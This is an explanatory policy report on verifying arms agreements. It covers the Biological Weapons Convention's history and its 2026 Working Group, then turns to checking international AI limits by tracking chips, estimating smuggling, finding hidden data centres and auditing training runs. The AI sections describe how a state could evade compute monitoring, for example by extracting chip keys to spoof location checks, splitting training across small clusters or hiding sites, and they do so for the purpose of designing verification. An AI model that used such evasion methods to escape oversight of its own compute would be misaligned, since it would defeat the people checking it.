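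Many of the organisms also occur in nature, unlike highly enriched uranium. The bacterium that causes anthrax lives in soil in many parts of the world and infects livestock, so a trace of it near a laboratory may have an innocent origin.

Biology also has no equivalent of the significant quantity. The nuclear figure is imperfect, but it starts from the physics of a chain reaction, which sets a rough minimum for any bomb. Biological agents differ enormously in their effects, and a small amount of a living agent can multiply into a large one. During treaty negotiations in the 1990s, Russia pressed for lists of agents and threshold quantities. Many other delegations resisted, because a threshold would seem to permit anything below it and so weaken the general purpose criterion. Without a quantity to detect, inspectors have no basis for a timeliness goal.

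### What inspectors could check instead

Inspectors could still examine the agents themselves by comparing a laboratory's inventory with the contents of its freezers, taking samples, and identifying the organisms by their genes. A clean result would show only that the tests detected no undeclared agents in the places sampled that day. It would not show that the declared agents were for peaceful purposes, and tests for a list of known agents cannot establish compliance with a ban that is not limited to listed agents.

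VERIBIO, a research project in Hamburg, aims to monitor industrial bioprocesses without revealing the manufacturer's confidential process. According to the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026), the project uses a machine-learning model to detect when the "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain departs from what is expected, which might mean that someone has substituted a strain that produces a harmful agent. The work is at an early stage, and even a reliable version could confirm only that a declared plant is running its declared process.

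Equipment is easier to count than microbes. Inspectors could tag fermenters, freeze-dryers and aerosol test chambers, and compare a plant's capacity with its declared output. Governments in the Australia Group, an informal export control arrangement, already license exports of sensitive types. The operator of a plant with far more capacity than its products need would have to explain the excess, although vaccine makers have good reasons to keep spare capacity for epidemics. A clean inspection would show that the equipment is where the state said it was and that its size fits the stated work, but not what the tanks had contained between visits.

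Facilities are more visible still. Few laboratories are built to handle the most dangerous pathogens, and states could declare them together with vaccine plants and biodefence centres. Since 1987 the parties have agreed to exchange annual reports, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-containment laboratories, unusual outbreaks and vaccine production. In most years fewer than half of them have sent a report, and no international body checks the contents. Inspectors who found a declared site's layout, staffing and safety arrangements consistent with its declaration would have reason to think that it was not a weapons plant. They would learn nothing about undeclared sites, and there are far too many ordinary microbiology laboratories to visit.

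Inspectors may learn more about a laboratory's purpose from its staff and records than from its equipment. They could interview scientists separately, read laboratory notebooks and purchase orders, compare the laboratory's budget with its publications, and ask why staff received particular vaccinations. A clean result means that these accounts agree. A cover story can achieve that for a while, but it has to stay consistent across hundreds of documents and every employee who might talk. These checks are also the most intrusive, because they expose commercial plans, medical records and unpublished research.

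### Orders for synthetic DNA

Orders for synthetic DNA are a newer candidate for verification. Laboratories often send the sequence they need to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it back, so the companies have records of who ordered which sequences. Many of them have long screened orders voluntarily, comparing each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking the customer's identity.

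The United States issued a national policy on screening synthetic DNA orders on 5 November 2026, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which draws on reporting in the journal Science. Researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must verify customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary screening to checked compliance real progress, but he was unsure whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is responsible for enforcing the policy, would have the money to do so.

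The policy covers only part of the market. It does not bind customers without federal money, as the title of NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* suggests. NTI wants Congress to extend the duty to them. The policy also applies only in the United States. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that synthesis is one of several ways to alter an organism. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. It suggests that American market-access rules may lead suppliers elsewhere to adopt screening for economic reasons, without a multilateral agreement.

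The general purpose criterion also complicates screening. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on 2 October that an American standard was about to change the test from resemblance to function. Suppliers would have to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The promised guidance had not appeared. A test of function would stay useful longer than a list, but it still would not reveal the customer's purpose, since vaccine researchers order dangerous sequences too.

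A clean screening record shows that no order at the participating companies raised a concern that the customer could not answer. Screening is useful against individuals and small groups, who depend on suppliers, but a clean record is weaker evidence about a government, which can license its own supplier. For a treaty, the records would be most useful as one more check on a state's declarations.

### Counting growth media in Iraq

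The best-known success of biological inspection came from counting imports. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission had to find and dismantle Iraq's biological, chemical and missile programmes. Iraq denied that it had ever made biological weapons. The inspectors asked supplier countries for export records and found that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrient mixtures on which laboratories and factories grow bacteria.

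Iraq said the growth media were for hospital diagnostic tests. But its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the shipments would have lasted them almost two centuries. Hospitals also buy media in small packages, because the contents spoil after opening, but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. About 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq said it had sent this material to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it in 1991.

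The records contradicted the explanation. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted producing anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin for a weapons programme, but it still denied filling any weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had directed the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads.

The count worked because inspectors compared the supply with a stated peaceful use. In effect, they applied the general purpose criterion by asking whether the quantity was justified, so they did not need to find any bacteria. But several conditions were unusual. Iraq bought its media abroad, so suppliers had records. It had also lost a war, and the Security Council kept sanctions in place while the questions remained open.

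Iraq's missing growth media were good evidence of past production but a poor guide to what it still had. Iraq never fully accounted for the media, and inspectors used the gap to estimate how much more anthrax it could have made than it had declared. In 2003, American officials cited those estimates as grounds for believing that Iraq still held anthrax. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, found no stocks and judged that Iraq had probably destroyed them in 1991 and 1992.

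### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union committed the gravest known violation of the BWC, despite being one of its three depositaries, the governments that hold the treaty's official texts. In the years after it signed in 1972, it expanded its biological weapons work, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and did make some civilian products. The whole effort employed tens of thousands of people.

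In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory and raised the matter under the convention's consultation article. No inspector had the right to visit the site. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then visited the city and showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone that was downwind of the laboratory on one particular day.

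Outsiders learned the size of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where they saw equipment and capacity that their hosts could not plausibly explain by civilian work. The hosts denied any offensive purpose and refused access to some rooms, citing quarantine rules. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, but they had no proof that would have forced an admission.

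In September 1992 Britain, Russia and the United States agreed on reciprocal visits. Officials toured some non-military sites, including plants of the American drug company Pfizer. But the three countries never agreed on rules for visits to Russia's military biological laboratories, and the process ended within a few years.

Both sides of the verification debate cite this history. Sceptics point out that civilian activity hid a large programme for nearly two decades, and that experts who visited its buildings could not prove its purpose. Supporters reply that the Soviet Union had accepted no duty to declare those buildings or admit anyone to them. When experts did visit, their observations agreed with the account of the defector, Pasechnik. The visits therefore worked well for testing an accusation, though they might not have led to one without him.

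### VEREX and the protocol

In 1991 the parties set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. It met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures. Some, such as declarations, satellite images and surveys of scientific publications, needed no visit. Others, such as interviews, visual inspection, audits, sampling, medical examinations and continuous monitoring by instruments or resident staff, took place on site.

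The experts concluded that no single measure could determine whether a state was complying, but that some measures would work better in combination than separately. They found that the measures could be useful "to varying degrees" in raising confidence through greater openness, but did not promise that they would detect violations. On this basis the parties opened negotiations in 1995 on a legally binding protocol.

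By March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of more than 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, helped clear up doubtful declarations, and investigated suspected violations. Hosts would have been allowed to protect sensitive information during visits.

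On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support the protocol, even with amendments. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a government that wanted biological weapons, and would expose national security and business secrets. He thought the traditional approach to arms control did not work for biology. American officials also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls, which some developing countries wanted to restrict. The American drug industry had opposed routine visits for years.

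The European Union and most other delegations had been ready to finish the work from Tóth's text. They argued that declarations and random visits would make declared sites riskier to use as cover, and that investigations would give governments a way to act on suspicion, though they did not claim that the text would expose every violation. Some critics of the American decision added that the United States had itself demanded several of the limits on visits that weakened the text.

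Mahley's objection was strongest on detection, since visits to declared sites rarely find undeclared ones. It was weaker on the disclosure of trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force since 1997, and its inspectors were already visiting commercial chemical plants under rules that protect such secrets. Biotechnology companies may well have more to lose, because a single strain can hold much of a product's value, but trial visits could have tested whether they did.

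The negotiations stopped. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes discussion of verification as largely stagnant since then and calls the convention essentially "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

### The Working Group in 2026

In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a Working Group to strengthen it. The group decides by consensus, and its seven subjects include compliance and verification. Diplomatic conditions looked better after September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. The Trench's *Evidence Poisoning* says the speech seemed to depart from more than two decades of American opposition.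 The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* is more cautious, because it found no official text of the speech and other parts of the government may not have agreed to its unscripted digressions. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system cannot create a regime the parties have not agreed to, but could help them compare and interpret the information they share.

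The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair issued that October and has since revised, would take the modest step of creating another group, open to all parties, to develop verification measures. The aims of these measures would include detecting and deterring violations and "building confidence in compliance". The new group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and remote checks, investigations of alleged violations, and a possible new organisation. It would report to the review conference due in 2032. In the meantime, the draft would add three staff to the convention's support unit, which has four.

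At the February 2026 session, the United States proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks or convert them to peaceful use. Many delegations objected. Some wanted the new group to examine all the convention's provisions, including Article X, on peaceful cooperation and trade. Delegations also argued over the words "possible legally-binding measures".

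The ninth session met in Geneva on 17–21 August. On the last day the Dutch delegate, who was leading the talks on verification, proposed three sub-paragraphs modelled on Article I. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that the first covers prohibited activities, the second covers agents and toxins, including their quantities, and the third covers equipment and means of delivery. The meeting accepted them, so the parties have agreed on a list of things to discuss but not on how to check them.

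Progress on the draft looks fast when measured by length. Delegations had formally agreed on about half of it in December 2025, according to CBW Events, and about 70% in February, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the end of August, they had accepted 93.5% formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But this acceptance is provisional until they adopt the whole draft. The remaining text includes old disputes over the role of consensus and over export restrictions, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also identifies as deeply contested. Iran and Russia had raised the main objections at recent sessions. Iran submitted the only working paper before the August meeting, proposing a ban on attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

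The tenth session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and the group's mandate expires after it. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told the August meeting that he remained optimistic. According to the UN transcript of the closing session, he also warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie reports that some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would be better. He thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be an obvious choice.

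### Proof or confidence in compliance

Those who call verification infeasible usually mean that no affordable set of inspections could detect a hidden programme with high probability. The evidence supports this view. Every object inspectors could examine has lawful uses, inspectors searching for undeclared sites have no radiation or material balance to guide them, and an inspection that finds no violations shows only that the places visited were in order.

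Supporters of a lower standard accept most of this and ask for evidence of how likely it is that a state is complying. CBW Events reported during the 2022 conference that an American official, Bonnie Jenkins, had used similar language in proposing a working group on measures that could "enhance assurance of compliance". VERTIC, a London verification group, and King's College London have started to work out what such measures might detect, borrowing the IAEA's method of mapping the routes a state could take to a weapon. UNIDIR reports that they applied this method to hypothetical biological programmes, listed the observable signs at each stage, and found that the existing confidence-building measures did not capture all of them.

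Weak checks can be more useful in biology than they seem. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that everyone can see the new weapons once a state succeeds in arming, but the Soviet biological arsenal stayed hidden after it existed. If a cheater can hide its success, it loses the reward only if the programme is detected. Raising the chance of detection in each period from 5% to 20% therefore makes that loss four times as likely, even though inspectors would still miss the programme four times out of five in any given period.

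False alarms weaken this argument. The convention had 184 parties in 2022. Suppose two of them have secret programmes, and a set of checks flags half of the violators and 5% of the innocent states. The checks would flag one violator and about nine innocent states. Governments that treated each flag as an accusation would usually be wrong and would soon stop trusting the system. A flag is therefore useful only as a reason to ask questions. Ifft's advice to report an "ambiguity" allows for this.

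Innocent states would also benefit from a way to answer accusations. In 2022 Russia claimed that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States and Ukraine denied. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention held a consultative meeting that reached no conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council to create a commission of investigation, and only China voted with it. A standing inspectorate could have visited the laboratories and reported what it found. That would have given other governments better evidence than the two sides' statements, though it would not have proved that no military work took place.

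Verification depends heavily on the power to follow up. Iraq first gave a false account of its growth media, and changed it because inspectors kept returning with better questions while sanctions continued. A voluntary system could produce the same suspicious import figure, but the state could refuse the next visit. The dispute in Geneva over the words "legally-binding" therefore matters more than the choice among VEREX's 21 measures.

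## AI chips: counting and locating hardware

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI start with hardware, because inspectors can count it. An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple arithmetic operations at once, which training and running models requires. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and cost roughly $30,000 in 2025. Developers of the most advanced models need thousands of these chips working together.

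*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing power is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models. Training uses enough electricity for outsiders to notice, governments can deny chips to a buyer, and the number of arithmetic operations measures scale.

### A handful of suppliers

The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, known as high-bandwidth memory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026),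 in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that with so few suppliers, governments could track every new AI chip from the factory, and could halt production if tracking failed.

Ownership is concentrated too. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. An agreement between those two governments would therefore cover roughly four-fifths of that computing power.

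Inspectors could also compare chip output with the supply of parts, as United Nations inspectors in Iraq compared growth media with hospital demand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a public dataset of how much advanced logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers consume. If memory makers had shipped enough memory for a million processors and chip designers had declared only 900,000, inspectors would need an explanation for the difference.

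Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. But Ansari expects production to spread eventually, and warns that developing and installing the hardware safeguards a treaty would most need could take about as long as the concentration lasts.

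### Where the likeness to uranium ends

In one respect chips are easier to account for than uranium. They are separate items with serial numbers, so a count has none of the measurement error that troubles a reprocessing plant, and any shortfall means a mistake or a missing chip. Inspectors do not even have to count them all. If an operator has removed 1% of the chips in a large facility, a random check of 300 serial numbers finds at least one gap with a probability of

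1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

To detect the removal of 0.1% of a facility's chips with 95% confidence, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips, whether the facility holds 50,000 or 500,000.

Chips become harder to track once they leave the building. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation that identifies them at close range, while a chip in a crate emits no such signal and a running chip gives off heat like any other computer. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find.

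A prohibited training run also leaves a chip physically unchanged, and the chip can be used for another the next day. A reactor, by contrast, changes the fuel inside it, so inspectors can compare the spent fuel with the operator's account of how the reactor ran. An inventory shows where chips are, but inspectors need other methods to learn what the chips have computed.

Finally, AI chips have ordinary commercial uses. Google and Meta use them to recommend content and select advertisements, and cloud companies rent them out. OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a registry of owners would not show who uses them. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, AI chips are highly integrated into the economy, and inspectors who examine them closely may learn a great deal about businesses unrelated to the agreement.

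### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement must control every group of chips large enough to be used to break it. They divide the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips.

The most detailed rules for monitored chips come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which each state would move its AI chips into declared facilities and register them within 120 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections to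 each other, and the state would update it every 90 days. A state would have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that an operator could not write off chips and then repair them.

Scher and Thiergart consider a chip registry with physical inspections feasible with existing technology. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the registry, and cameras would monitor the racks and exits between visits. Owners could keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

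Occasional visits would not be enough to detect prohibited training in time. The draft treaty bans training new models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s would reach that limit in 1.2 days. The IAEA's shortest timeliness goal for detecting diverted nuclear material is one month. The draft therefore gives inspectors continuous physical access until engineers develop reliable ways to monitor chips remotely.

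If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the operator can switch it off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this last resort when they judge the task technically solvable, since all the chips in a facility share a power supply. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or whether a company would let its data centre be shut down because an inspector had doubts. Resistance from companies could stop an agreement well before any technical problem did.

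### Bringing new chips under monitoring

New chips are easier to track than old ones because inspectors can start at the factory. Scher and colleagues would monitor processors and memory from manufacture through testing, packaging, sale and installation in a declared facility. Factories that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a member of the United Nations, so it probably could not join an agreement as an ordinary party. The draft cites as precedent the IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

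Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today, because the plant would be too large and complex. Detecting secret factories would become harder if less advanced chips became good enough for dangerous training, since smaller factories could make those.

A chip could also help prove its location. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its stored secret key, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip no more than about 1,000 km away along the cable. The operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Replies to several servers narrow the position to a region without revealing the building, which eases the disclosure problem.

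The secret key is the weak point, because someone who extracted it could install it in another device at the approved location and move the real chip anywhere. H100s already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted in November 2024 that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state, and thought that secure location checks were at least two years away. They thought it would be quicker to add a separate secure processor to existing chips inside a tamper-proof enclosure, so that an attempt to extract the key might, for example, destroy the chip. They expected the device to take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit. But workers can fit it only to chips whose location they already know.

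A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and repeated an estimate that a mechanism able to resist covert tampering by a state would take two to five years. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as IAEA seals do, instead of hardware that nobody can break into. That standard is easier to reach, but it works only if inspectors eventually see the chip.

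Weaker checks may be enough against commercial smugglers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reported in April that the Chip Security Act, a bill to prevent the diversion of American chips to China and other adversaries, was moving through Congress. The version introduced in 2025 would have required exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. Chips already in use would need a software update, which Scher and colleagues point out owners could decline to install.

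### The smuggling record

American export controls provide the best evidence of how chips go missing after a sale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

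Epoch AI estimated chip diversion in two ways. It added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled that up to account for undetected cases. It also multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by how much each one sold. Both methods rely on guesses. For example, the share of diversion that is detected could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

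The largest case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that was sending the servers on to China. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China and implies that much more did.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is closer to the problem an inspector would face. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but when Nvidia catalogued the hardware at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Like material unaccounted for in a nuclear plant, the gap of roughly 50,000 is a reason to investigate, not proof of diversion. Epoch AI's calculations include the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

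Trade statistics contain a similar gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. The IAEA also looks for such mismatches in nuclear trade. They can have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a port on their way from a third country, but Epoch AI considers this one consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, reported in September that restricted chips were still reaching China through universities and South-East Asian intermediaries.

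The export controls did not include a registry, so this record does not show that one would fail. Buyers did not have to report where their chips were, and no inspector counted them routinely. But the smuggled chips would be a serious problem on the first day of an agreement. Selling them is legal within China, so Beijing could order their owners to declare them, but other governments would have no reliable total to check the declaration against.

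### Finding hidden chips

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. These figures probably count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch has identified the facilities that house about 3 million chips, only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites visible in public sources. Governments could require companies to disclose where the rest are. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips would still have no known owner after further tracing, which is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

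Satellites can find large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

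A facility a tenth as large can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. One with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The 10 MW threshold comes from a single open-source project that used a program to classify buildings in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish a detection limit, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents but are unsure about sites with 1,000.

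Electricity records help in about the same range. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit each one. Above 0.1 MW the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary commercial customers have similar demand.

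Deliberate concealment makes data centres harder to find. A state could put chips inside a working smelter or bury the power lines, though Scher and colleagues note that satellites could see the digging. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. To find such sites, inspectors would depend on informants, since a secret data centre needs technicians, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might reveal it.

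Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from manufacture to searching for the buildings that house them. They think a search may be effective if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips matter, but that it would still be less robust than tracking. If inspectors could track new chips perfectly, they would need to search only once, for the chips that existed when the agreement began.

### How far the requirement falls

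The size of the site inspectors must find depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs. Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves on average 35% of that, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips needed is:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 33,000

At one kilowatt per chip, the ratio used for the satellite figure, 33,000 chips draw 33 MW, about three times the level below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for the same result has historically fallen threefold a year. At that rate, the run would need 11,000 chips and 11 MW after one year, and about 3,700 chips and just under 4 MW after two, well below the satellite limit.

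The rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the computation language models needed to reach a given score at predicting text halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table applies both ends of that range to the same run.

| Power needed for the same result | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
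| Halving every 14 months | 33 MW | 18 MW | 10 MW |
| Threefold fall each year | 33 MW | 11 MW | 4 MW |
| Halving every 5 months | 33 MW | 6 MW | 1 MW |

Even at the slowest rate, the run reaches the satellite limit in two years. The starting figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, which would mean 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and a first-year total of 46 MW. Newer chips do more work per watt, which lowers the total. Together these corrections could move the date by some months.

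A larger doubt is whether progress at predicting text carries over to dangerous abilities, which nobody has measured in the same way. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing requirement 7.2-fold. A similar advance would immediately reduce the 33 MW run to less than 5 MW, and inspectors might have no warning.

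The example also assumes that a violator wants to finish quickly. A cluster of 10,000 chips could finish the original run in 330 days, even without better methods. Four sites of about 8 MW each could share the work and finish in 100 days if they could exchange data fast enough. Companies avoid such arrangements because they are less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart caution against assuming that a state would reject them for that reason.

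The computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the chips needed for a given run are a smaller share of the total stock each year. The 33,000 chips in the example are already 0.16% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's low and high estimates of smuggling differ by 1.3 million, about 40 times the number the run requires. Inspectors at a large reprocessing plant face the same difficulty when their measurement error exceeds a significant quantity.

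### Limits in proposed agreements

Some proposals therefore set very low limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give numbers: the draft by Scher and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues on a "pause button" for AI, the plan *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts their limits on cluster speed into H100s, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each.

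| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Oversight of training runs above | Oversight of clusters above | Clusters banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |

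Satellites could help enforce the two bans on large clusters. They could do little to enforce any of the lower limits, because the sites would look like ordinary buildings.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because a violator with a cluster of that size, using faster low-precision arithmetic at half its full speed, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The cluster would also cost about $500,000, so hobbyists would rarely own one. To stop owners from splitting one cluster into several small ones, the paper defines a cluster as chips that share a site, work together, or have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second. The parties would need to agree on the unit, because the draft measures an H100 by 16-bit arithmetic and Epoch AI by 8-bit arithmetic, and the two measures can rank other chips differently.

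The draft treaty's deadline of 120 days for states to locate and register every cluster above the limit is optimistic. Its own appendix projects that registering clusters of 100 will take until about day 100, and clusters of 16 until the second year. For the smallest clusters, the appendix relies on compulsory reporting, sales records, undercover police operations, payments to owners who hand in their chips, and whistleblowers. These methods could work well when a government wants to find chips that its citizens are hiding, but they are much weaker when the government itself is hiding them, because it controls the police and the records.

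A fixed limit of 16 chips would also become less effective over time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. After another year of threefold gains in training efficiency, an equally capable model would need 10²⁴ FLOP, which the 16 unmonitored chips could deliver in two years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Their draft therefore also prohibits research into more efficient training methods. Inspectors would have to check the work of possibly tens of thousands of researchers, mostly through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

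## Training runs: checking what the chips did

Most proposed AI agreements restrict what chips compute. An inspector walking through a data centre sees the same racks and cables whether a training run is prohibited or permitted, and when the run ends, its only product is a file. Inspectors therefore depend on the operator's records and on measurements taken while the chips are working.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem into four questions. Did the declared run take place as the operator described it? Did it obey the rules? Did the known chips do anything else? Does the state have chips it never declared? Tracking and searching for chips addresses the last question, but the other three need evidence about what the chips computed.

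### Logs and billing records

The cheapest evidence already exists. Cloud companies record how many chips each customer used and for how long, because they have to send bills. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of these records, with a simple formula for each customer:

computation (FLOP) = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach on average. A customer who runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 35% utilisation performs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% the total is just over 10²⁵, the threshold for extra duties on developers under the European Union's AI Act. A modest error in estimating utilisation can therefore put a run on the wrong side of the threshold.

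A customer can also rent from three companies and look like a small client to each, so the audits need providers to share information. Ansari rates billing records as usable today but notes that they leave out companies' own data centres. He found in April 2026 that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers to report their own computing figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

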